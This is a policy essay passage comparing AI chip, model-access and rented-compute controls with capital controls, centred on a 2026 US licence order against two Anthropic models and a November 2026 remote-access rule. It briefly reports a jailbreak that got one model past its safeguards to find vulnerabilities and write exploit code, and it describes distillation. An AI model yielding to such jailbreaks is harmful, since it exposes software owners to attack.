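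A ban on new deliveries would shrink this stock slowly. If a tenth of the chips failed each year and the developer couldn't replace them, it would have about 73,000 left after three years. But if training efficiency kept improving by a factor of two and a half a year, those 73,000 chips could then do as much as more than a million of them can today.

New hardware doesn't solve this problem either, because chips already in use lack the extra circuits and redesigned ones would take years to replace them. In *Part III* of a report on hardware guarantees for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn that developers could legally stockpile older chips and build powerful clusters from them. They suggest that an international body keep a registry of such chips.

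A software update might let some existing chips accept licences. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests changing the firmware, the basic software that controls the chip, and relying on a start-up check that rejects unauthorised versions. The owner could bring each licence to the chip on a physical drive, so the chip wouldn't need an internet connection. This could work for a developer that wanted to prove it was keeping an agreement, but one that didn't want the limit could decline to install the update.

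Without such a mechanism, a government needs authority over whoever runs the data centre. It can order a company on its own territory to limit a training run and send inspectors to check. Ansari rates inspection as possible with current technology, although it takes a lot of staff and can't provide continuous monitoring. A cloud company can also suspend a customer's account, but that has no effect on a developer that owns its chips.

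Malaysia could hold money that had already arrived because its own banks and brokers handled the withdrawals. The United States has comparable authority over data centres on its own soil, but its chip export rules don't restrict American developers' purchases there. It has much less authority over a Chinese developer's data centre in China. It can block further chips, repairs and software updates, but it can't make the developer switch off chips already in the data centre.

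## Can access to models be made to require approval?

Access to a model through an API is much easier to cut off than access to chips in a foreign data centre. If an American company keeps a model's weights on its own computers, the US government can order the company to block foreign users. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department did this by requiring a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. Within hours, no customers could use them, including Americans.

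### How a bank holds a payment

Under the Cypriot rule of March 2013, depositors needed approval to send more than €5,000 a day abroad. Suppose a woman in Nicosia asks her bank to send €20,000 to a school in London. The bank passes her papers to the authorities and leaves the money in her account unless they approve the payment. Other customers' payments go through as usual in the meantime.

Requiring approval works for payments because each payment is a single event with an amount and a destination, so the bank can hold one without holding the rest. The bank also knows where its customers live because it asked for their addresses and identity papers when they opened their accounts. If a new rule treats residents and non-residents differently, the bank can sort its customers using records it already has.

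### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defending software against attack. Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

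On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to have a licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick explained how to apply and threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that night. Its other models stayed available.

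| Date | What happened | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | General public | A few trusted partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires licences for foreign persons | None | None |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts a list of organisations | None | Listed organisations, as Anthropic reconnects them |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the licence requirement | None yet | Listed organisations |
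| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | General public | Listed organisations, with more to follow |

Published accounts disagree on some of these dates. The law firm Mayer Brown puts the exemption one week after the first letter, but the two letters are dated two weeks apart. Another firm, Spencer Fane, counts 18 days offline, which is how long the licence requirement lasted. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) gives 30 June as the date Fable 5 returned, but Anthropic's notice gives 1 July.

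### What the two sides said

Lutnick told Anthropic that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that the order was a reluctant last resort after Anthropic refused officials' request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model.

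Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same attack demonstration. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

Anthropic ran these tests itself, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter backing its position. Anthropic also says that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government never published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether it knew of anything worse than the Amazon report. Officials did have some reason to worry about future jailbreaks. Anthropic conceded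 in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair process grounded in technical facts. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a security researcher who thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its products as dangerous in every press release. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, found it absurd that an administration willing to export advanced chips to China would stop the British from using American models.

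### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular item or customer. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. Commerce has sent them fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Anthropic letter was far broader because it covered every foreign person.

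Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation fits the fear Lutnick described, but it doesn't obviously justify requiring licences for civilian users in countries such as Canada.

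The bigger legal difficulty is that API access doesn't move the model. The user sends a request and receives an answer, while the weights stay where they are. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export, provided no underlying technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Lawyers at Mayer Brown interpret the bill as a sign that BIS still lacked that power.

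If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that sending a model's answers to a user counts as a release, because the user never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

Rozenshtein was more open to the government's case. A model's answer might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build or use something on the control list, such as equipment for cyberattacks. That would support requiring licences for those answers. To restrict the whole model on this ground, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't block them, which was the factual point in dispute.

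Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to strike down the order. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week later, so Anthropic could restore access without a court ruling on whether the order was lawful.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, had asked whether Commerce followed the consultation process that the 2018 law sets out for emerging technologies. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

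### How approval became a shutdown

A licence requirement is not a ban, and Anthropic could in principle have kept serving Americans. But it needed to know which users were American, and companies rarely record the category the order used. Capital controls generally depend on residency, whereas export rules treat everyone except citizens and lawful permanent residents as foreign. An Indian engineer who has worked in Seattle for five years on a temporary visa is a US resident to her bank but a foreign person under the order.

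API access makes sorting users even harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many people reach a model through another company's product. Suppose a hospital in Ohio uses software that sends its staff's questions to Fable 5. Anthropic sees the software company's account, but not whether a nurse from Ohio or a visiting doctor from Spain typed the question.

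The penalties made caution the only sensible choice. Suppose 70 of every 100 users are American, but the company can't tell which. It loses some revenue if it refuses an American, but risks prosecution if it serves a foreigner. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, too little time to collect passports from what it estimated were hundreds of millions of users.

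Governments that impose capital controls have faced this problem too. In March 2013, Cyprus closed its banks for nearly two weeks, which cut everyone off from their accounts. The government had planned the closure and used the time to prepare its controls, and it reopened the banks only when the controls were ready. In Anthropic's case, the rule came before any such preparation, and the company had to work out how anyone could follow it.

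Commerce's exemption of 26 June avoided the nationality problem by approving organisations instead of people. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies, including all their foreign employees, could use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The exemption also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. A provider can easily apply a list like this because it knows which organisation each account belongs to.

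The list gave officials wide discretion. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time". OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, without any published order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was fine but objected to the government "picking the customers", according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026).

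An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for sharing new models with the government before release, and it stated that it did not create mandatory licensing. After the Anthropic case, the scheme was less voluntary in practice. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had ways to limit the spread of their models if they stayed out of it.

The final settlement relied on screening requests rather than users. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, and found that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. If the classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. This is much more like a bank holding a single payment, since one request stops and the rest continue. However, the classifier also flags more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also promised to look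 for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, and Commerce kept the right to bring back the licence requirement.

### Whom the directive slowed

Unlike the chip rules, this order interfered with an American AI developer's work at home. For two weeks, foreign researchers at Anthropic could not legally use the company's two newest models. Rozenshtein warned that such a rule might exclude some of the people needed to fix the weakness, and would over time make foreign talent hard to recruit. But the order did not limit training runs, and American staff could keep working. Ball speculated that people who want AI development to slow down, perhaps including some at Anthropic, might welcome the order.

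For developers elsewhere, the loss was small. A company in Berlin that used Fable 5 to write code could switch the same evening to Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model. A longer ban on all the leading American models would be much more serious, and customers have now seen that it could happen. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that countries without a leading AI developer should treat access to these models as something a foreign government can revoke within days. It suggests that these countries negotiate guarantees and keep models with published weights in reserve.

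Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, regards it as a security problem that needs better rules, not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. Christakis may well be right about the intention, but a company planning its software would probably make the same backup arrangements either way. William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, recalls in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls on encryption and satellites also encouraged buyers to look elsewhere.

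### A copy that nobody can recall

Approval has much less room for error if the developer sends the weights themselves. When the woman in Nicosia pays the school, her balance falls by €20,000. But a company that sends its model's weights abroad still has them, so an unreported transfer leaves no gap in the accounts.

Copying is also quick. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and takes about six hours to send over a one-gigabit internet line. The recipient needs at least 35 H100s to hold the model in memory, but training a model of that size takes tens of thousands of chips.

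Caps and taxes make little sense for model weights. Even a quota of one copy wouldn't limit their spread, because the first recipient could make a thousand more. Requiring approval before the first copy leaves is the only one of the four financial tools that clearly suits weights, and a mistake can't be undone. The Commerce Department could restore the licence requirement for Fable 5, and Anthropic could cut off every user, but if Anthropic had published the weights, neither could do anything about the copies.

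The United States wrote an approval rule for model weights in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which also capped chip exports, created a new classification, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of the most advanced models. A company would have needed a licence to send these weights to any country, although businesses based in allied countries could have received them without one if they met certain conditions. The bureau was worried about theft, since a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere immediately.

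The classification applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. Like other fixed FLOP limits, it would have loosened as training became more efficient. If training efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year, a developer could have matched a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in early 2025 using less than a fifth of the computing by November 2026, and the new model's weights would have fallen outside the rule.

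Published weights were exempt whatever the size of the training run. A developer would therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one bank in São Paulo, but not to post them online for everyone, including people in China. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) gives the practical reason that nobody can contain weights after publication. That is a good reason not to chase copies, but a poor one for letting the developer publish in the first place. BIS's own justification was that it wanted to control only the most serious risks and leave most AI technology alone.

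BIS also said that the rule put no new restrictions on API access. So in 2025 the government planned to control weights but not access, and in 2026 it restricted access to two models whose owner had kept the weights.

4E091 stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS removed it with most of the Framework in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster reports. Commentators often wrongly describe it as gone by the time of the June directive. Rozenshtein writes that Trump rescinded the Framework immediately on returning to office, and the Harvard Law Review essay dates the rescission to May 2025. The United States now has no general licence requirement of this kind for weights, though Commerce could try to control a particular company's model by letter again.

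### What an API credit is

Many developers pay for API access in advance, with credits. Suppose a provider charges $5 for every million tokens its model reads and $25 for every million it writes. Sending 10,000 tokens of code and getting a 2,000-token answer then costs ten cents, so $1,000 in credits pays for 10,000 requests of that size.

A balance of credits is in dollars, but it isn't much like a bank deposit. A bank owes its depositors cash, which they can spend anywhere, while credits are a prepayment to one company for its own services. Customers usually can't get a refund or use the credits to pay anyone else, and the credits often expire after a year. In June, customers still had their full balances but couldn't spend them on Fable 5.

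Stockpiling API credits is nearly useless, unlike stockpiling chips. A developer that expects to lose access can buy credits in advance, but the provider can refuse to honour them the next day.

A provider can also slow a customer down without cutting it off. Providers already count every token for billing, and they commonly limit how many a customer may use per minute or per week. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic let some subscribers spend up to half their weekly allowance on it for the first week and charged credits after that, in effect a cap followed by a price. A government could order a cap or a tax on model use, and providers could apply it within days, although someone would still have to work out whom the order covered. Such measures match the financial tools much better than anything available for chips already in a data centre.

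### Location and ownership

The large American providers have turned away some foreign customers for years. Their published lists of supported countries omit China, and OpenAI began blocking API traffic from there in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic also began refusing companies, wherever they operate, that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it doesn't serve. US rules for rented compute now use similar tests based on where companies are headquartered.

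To apply these rules, a provider can look at the internet address a request comes from, the country that issued the payment card, the customer's phone number and, for large accounts, company records. Each check has weaknesses. A customer in Shanghai can route its traffic through Singapore, and a chain of holding companies can hide an owner. But providers can collect all of this information without asking every user for a passport. Anthropic could have followed an order to cut off customers in China, or those with Chinese owners, far more easily than an order that covered every foreign person. The narrower order would also have more closely matched the danger that Lutnick described.

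### Capability in the answers

Even a perfect block on transferring a model's weights would not contain all of its abilities, because another developer can copy some of them through distillation. The developer sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run.

Suppose a developer collects ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each. At $25 per million tokens, the ten billion tokens cost $250,000. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $210 million in rented chips, on the assumptions used earlier for a tax on compute. This comparison makes distillation look better than it is, since the developer still needs a decent model to start from and its own chips for the training, and the resulting model is usually worse than the original. Even so, buying the answers is a cheap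 way to avoid some of the experimentation and data-gathering that the first developer paid for.

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. Both can be right, because the dispute is mostly about permission. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but the leading American developers' terms restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models.

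Commerce could argue that access to a model amounts to a release of its technology, because users can distill the model. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that export rules already deal with a similar case. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but BIS doesn't treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is only partly convincing, because distillation at this price may be much easier than reconstructing source code.

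A licence officer reading individual answers would be unlikely to spot distillation, because a correct solution to a mathematics problem looks the same whether a student or a competing laboratory asked for it. The sign of distillation is a large volume of answers, so a cap on use might work better than approval. If each account could receive only ten million tokens a month, a developer that wanted ten billion within a month would need 1,000 accounts. Whether that slowed the developer would depend on how easily it could open accounts under other names.

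## Who counts as foreign when the computers are rented remotely?

A developer in Beijing can rent chips in Malaysia without importing any into China. Its engineers send their code and data over the internet, train a model in the Malaysian data centre and download the weights. For years US export rules did little to prevent this, because they mostly governed where chips were shipped. To restrict such rentals, regulators must decide which customers count as foreign, and they can't reliably tell that from the location of the computers.

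### Three tests and residency

A government could look at where the chips are, which is easy to check but treats the Malaysian data centre as Malaysian whoever rents it. It could look at where the user is, relying on internet addresses and payment cards. Or it could ask where the user's ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, has its head office. (The June order against Anthropic's models used citizenship and permanent residence instead.)

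Capital controls mostly use residency. In balance-of-payments statistics, people and firms are residents of the country where they have their main economic interest, usually because they have been there, or intend to stay, for a year or more. National laws differ in the details. The four tests give different answers about who is Chinese:

| Arrangement | Chips in China? | User in China? | Parent based in China? | Resident of China? |
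|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Beijing developer rents chips in Malaysia | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The developer's staff log in during a week's trip to Singapore | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The developer's Singapore subsidiary rents the chips | No | No | Yes | No |
| A German carmaker's Shanghai subsidiary rents chips in Frankfurt | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Residency is similar to the user's location, except that short trips don't change it. A company's residency also generally doesn't depend on who owns it, although British Columbia's tax on foreign home buyers did cover Canadian companies under foreign control.

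A finance ministry worried about foreign debt can reasonably ignore who owns the borrower. If a German company's Brazilian subsidiary owes $100 million abroad and earns reais, it has to buy dollars to repay the loan, just as a Brazilian-owned firm would. But if a Chinese developer's Singapore subsidiary trains a model, it can send the weights to Beijing within hours, so a government that wants to limit what the parent can do has good reason to look at ownership.

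Residency can mislead in finance too. After 2008, many companies from emerging economies borrowed dollars through offshore subsidiaries. In residency statistics, the debt was recorded in places such as the Cayman Islands, though the parent company often had to repay it. The Bank for International Settlements therefore also publishes figures on international bonds by nationality, defined as the country where the issuer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

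Suppliers have less room to restructure around controls than borrowers do. karimalmansour's *The Global Compute Cartel* compares chip controls with investment treaties, which typically define an investor by its place of incorporation, so energy companies routinely invest through Dutch or Luxembourg holding companies to get a treaty's protection. But Nvidia couldn't escape US export rules by moving to Singapore, because those rules follow the origin of the technology. A chip based on American designs remains under US control even if a Taiwanese factory makes it and a Singapore company sells it.

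### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security adopted the parent test for rented compute in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule limits what companies from the arms-embargoed countries and Macau can rent in data centres outside the United States. It does not limit American developers' access to compute.

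AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. Strictly, BIS still controls the supply of the chips, not their rental. A supplier needs a licence to send controlled chips to a data centre, or transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to firms that are headquartered in one of those places or whose ultimate parent is. BIS decides applications case by case.

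In export law, "knowing" something includes being aware that it is highly probable, and a supplier can't protect itself by deliberately not asking. BIS expects data centres, exporters and foreign foundries to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership or control.

The licence threshold equals about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Running for a year at 40 percent of their top speed, 760 H100s would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just short of the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. Renting them for the year at $3 an hour per chip would cost about $20 million. A Chinese company can therefore still do a good deal of research on rented chips without its supplier needing a licence, but it can't train a leading model this way.

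Total processing performance (TPP) measures capacity, not use, so the rule, taken literally, lets a data centre provide 700 H100s to a Chinese customer all year without a licence but requires one to provide 800 for a single day. Law firms' summaries leave some doubt about whether to count several customers separately or together. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, refers to compute for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese firms each rent 100 H100s at one site, their combined 15.8 million TPP is over the threshold, but each firm is far below it.

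An operator can't avoid the rule just by spreading the chips over several buildings. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If an operator rents 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta to Chinese firms on such a network, the total is 12.6 million TPP.

Three unrelated cloud companies with separate systems could apparently still each rent 700 H100s to the same developer. Combining those 2,100 chips for one training run would be difficult, but the developer could easily use them to run finished models for its customers. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to respond by training models at home and running them abroad.

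The rule also covers later changes of use. Suppose a Thai operator buys 2,000 H100s to serve local banks, and two years later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. Export law counts a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer, so the operator needs a licence even though the chips haven't moved. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale. The rule still applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server, because the exemption US rules often make for small amounts of American content in foreign products isn't available here.

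Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions". BIS can't easily reach chips that are already in Malaysia, so it relies on the operator's need for more of them. That threat is much weaker for a cloud company that has all the chips it needs than for one that is still growing.

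The rules exempt one large use of compute, commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos each user sees. Online shops and social media companies may use any amount of compute for this purpose because BIS does not think these systems pose the same threat. But the chips that run them can also train language models, so a data centre that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is doing, and electricity and network records are not always enough to tell.

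### Five countries and an exemption for American firms

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers chips unusually likely to be diverted to other countries. This requirement is based on the chips' destination, so a supplier to a Singapore hospital needs a licence even if no Chinese company will ever use the hospital's computers.

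BIS then adds a parent test in the buyer's favour. Companies with a head office or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files reports, which are monthly according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Three cases show how the two parts of the rule combine in Malaysia:

| Buyer of 2,000 H100s in Malaysia | Customers | Licence needed? |
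|---|---|---|
| American cloud company | Malaysian firms | No, if the supplier reports |
| Malaysian cloud company | Malaysian firms | Yes, because of the destination |
| American cloud company | A Chinese developer renting 1,000 of the chips | Yes, because of the customer |

The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, which have to wait for a decision before they can expand. It may also be practical, since the US government can more easily inspect an American company's records and punish its managers. A capital control that exempted foreign-owned banks and restricted local ones would be very unusual.

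The commerce secretary can add countries to the five after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. Governments that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions or a lower standing in the US export system. The rule therefore puts pressure on governments as well as companies, although each of the five governments still decides whether to help Washington by restricting its own firms from renting to Chinese customers.

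The rule's authorship was unusual too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, but gives no reason for this. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written. The BIS statement came during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) says is suspected of selling Chinese firms remote access to American chips.

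### Counting owners

A head office is usually easier to identify than a majority owner. ByteDance is headquartered in Beijing, but the company has said that global investors own about 60 percent of it. A test that required majority Chinese ownership might not cover ByteDance, but the November rule does. However, a company can move its head office. If a Chinese start-up moved its senior managers to Singapore and left its engineers in Shenzhen, a supplier would have to judge whether the move was real.

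The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a separate rule that does depend on ownership, although it is not in force. A company on the Entity List needs a licence to receive controlled goods, but it could try to buy them through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS published the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by listed firms. It suspended the rule that November, during a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

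The affiliates rule adds together the shares of different listed owners. If two listed companies held 30 percent and 25 percent of a cloud company, their combined share would be 55 percent, and the cloud company's suppliers would need a licence. If they then sold 6 percent to a friendly investor who wasn't on the list, they would hold 49 percent and the cloud company would fall outside the rule, even if the same people still ran it.

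Chains of ownership are harder to assess. If a listed company owns half of a holding company that owns half of a data-centre operator, the listed company's indirect stake in the operator is only 25 percent. The operator still counts under the Treasury's method for financial sanctions, on which BIS modelled the affiliates rule, because each link in the chain is at least half. If the listed company owned only 49 percent of the holding company, neither the holding company nor the operator would count, even if the holding company owned all of the operator.

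A supplier can check a list of names with ordinary software. To apply an ownership test, it also has to find the shareholders at every level, and some countries don't publish them. Shares change hands, and an owner may hide behind a nominee. A minority investor can also control a company through contracts or loans. A bank that applies a residency rule avoids most of this work because it only needs to know where its customer is based.

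Banks face the same difficulty with sanctions, so in this respect sanctions are a closer financial counterpart to the November rule than capital controls are. Renting adds more layers. Nvidia may sell chips to a server maker, which supplies a data-centre operator. The operator serves a cloud company, which rents the chips to a Singapore firm with a parent in Shenzhen. The rule covers both direct and indirect access, but the company at the start of this chain knows the least about the final user.

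### The dispute over the rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security makes a strong case that the control is "a logical extension of existing controls". A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary already needed a licence to take delivery of 1,000 H100s. Without the new rule, it could rent the same number from a nearby data centre and train the same model. Brazil closed a similar gap when it extended its tax on bonds to cover derivatives.

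BIS also argues that large amounts of rented compute could help restricted firms develop models for cyberattacks and weapons. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that America's most advanced AI chips were not for sale to its "foremost enemy". That is true of the fastest chips, but the US government had already approved H200 sales to ten Chinese firms by May. US policy is now more consistent than his statement suggests, because large purchases and large rentals of H200s both need a licence, which officials may grant.

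The rule's scope still has a large gap inside the United States. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. BIS's rule applies only when someone exports chips or transfers them within another country, so it doesn't cover chips that stay in Virginia. If the purpose is to limit what a Chinese developer can train, it makes little sense to restrict 1,000 chips in Johor and not 1,000 in Virginia. Even if American officials can watch a data centre on their own soil and shut it down quickly, that is a reason to supervise such access rather than leave it without a licence requirement.

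The rule can seem too broad to customers in the five countries. A Brazilian university with no Chinese partners has to wait for a licence because other buyers in Brazil might divert chips. Officials can approve such cases. The 12 million TPP threshold exempts data centres in most other countries that serve only small Chinese customers, but it doesn't help the university, because the requirement for the five countries depends on where the chips are going. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the counting of linked sites to be important subjects in companies' comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027.

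Early reports suggest the cost could be high. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean news site Chosun Biz that Nvidia had asked the firms that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers in the region that they can't fill existing orders, and some banks have paused lending for related projects. SemiAnalysis estimates, according to AIAIAI.FYI, that cloud companies and their customers had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of business by early December. That figure includes delays, so the permanent loss could be much smaller if BIS grants licences quickly.

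Suppliers seem to have stopped more than the rule requires, as Anthropic did in June. Shipments to American companies in those countries can continue without a licence, and BIS allowed some shipments already on their way to arrive by 21 December. But a manufacturer that can't yet tell which customers are safe to supply has a reason to pause all shipments.

A few days before the rule appeared, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, made a related objection to a bill with the same aim. They support some restrictions on China but think badly designed ones harm American interests. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Retaliation would add to the rule's harms, but officials could learn little from it about whether the rule will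 limit Chinese developers.

Lawyers also dispute BIS's account of what the rules previously allowed. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies "contestable". Wiley's lawyers conclude from BIS's 2009 and 2014 advice that the export rules did not previously bar data centres from renting to customers in places where exporting the chips themselves required a licence. *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (Michael Parekh, 2026) similarly argues that the Malaysian route was mostly a system that the US government chose.

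That advice covered renting out computing power, so it did not protect a supplier that lied about where the chips were going. BIS had also warned in May 2025 that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer would use the chips to train models for weapons or military intelligence. An operator that openly rented chips to an ordinary Chinese internet company has a much better defence. The 90-day deadline makes most sense if BIS expects that at least some of these services were legal when they began.

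## How much gets around the controls, and what do they change?

The November rule on rented compute is only weeks old, so nobody can yet measure its effect on Chinese developers. Capital controls have a much longer record, and economists have studied dozens of cases. They find fairly often that controls change the kind of money entering a country, and less often that controls change the amount.

### What cross-country studies find

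Magud, Reinhart and Rogoff (2011), in *Capital Controls*, reviewed more than 30 studies. They built an index from whether each study found that controls had reduced the volume of flows, shifted them towards longer maturities, eased pressure on the exchange rate, or given the central bank more freedom to set interest rates. On each outcome, a study scored 1 for yes, −1 for no, and 0 if it didn't address the question. In a second version of the index, they multiplied the scores by 0.1 for descriptive studies, 0.5 for more formal comparisons, and 1 for studies with proper statistical tests.

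Suppose a descriptive study finds that one country's controls reduced inflows, a rigorous study finds that they didn't, and a third study doesn't address the question. The country's simple average would be 0, but its weighted average would be −0.3.

By the review's scoring, controls on inflows lengthened maturities and gave central banks more freedom. The evidence on exchange rates was more disputed, and the controls did not seem to reduce the net volume of inflows. However, 11 of the 24 single-country studies of inflows were about Chile, so the review is better evidence about Chile than about controls in general. Among controls on outflows, only Malaysia's had much systematic evidence of success. A revised version, also called *Capital Controls* (2018), concluded that controls fail in practice more often than not.

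*Capital Controls* (Klein, 2012) compared 44 countries from 1995 to 2010. Some had "walls", long-standing controls on many kinds of asset, and others had "gates", temporary controls on a few kinds. Once Klein adjusted for countries' income, neither type had much effect on financial booms, economic growth or the exchange rate, with a few exceptions. Credit and asset prices did grow more slowly in countries with walls, but those countries were also poorer on average.

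Klein still expected temporary controls ("gates") to be evaded more than long-standing ones ("walls"). A country that opens its markets acquires banks and investors who know how to move money abroad, and they keep that knowledge when controls are imposed. A country with long-standing controls already has the inspectors and reporting systems that temporary controls require at short notice.

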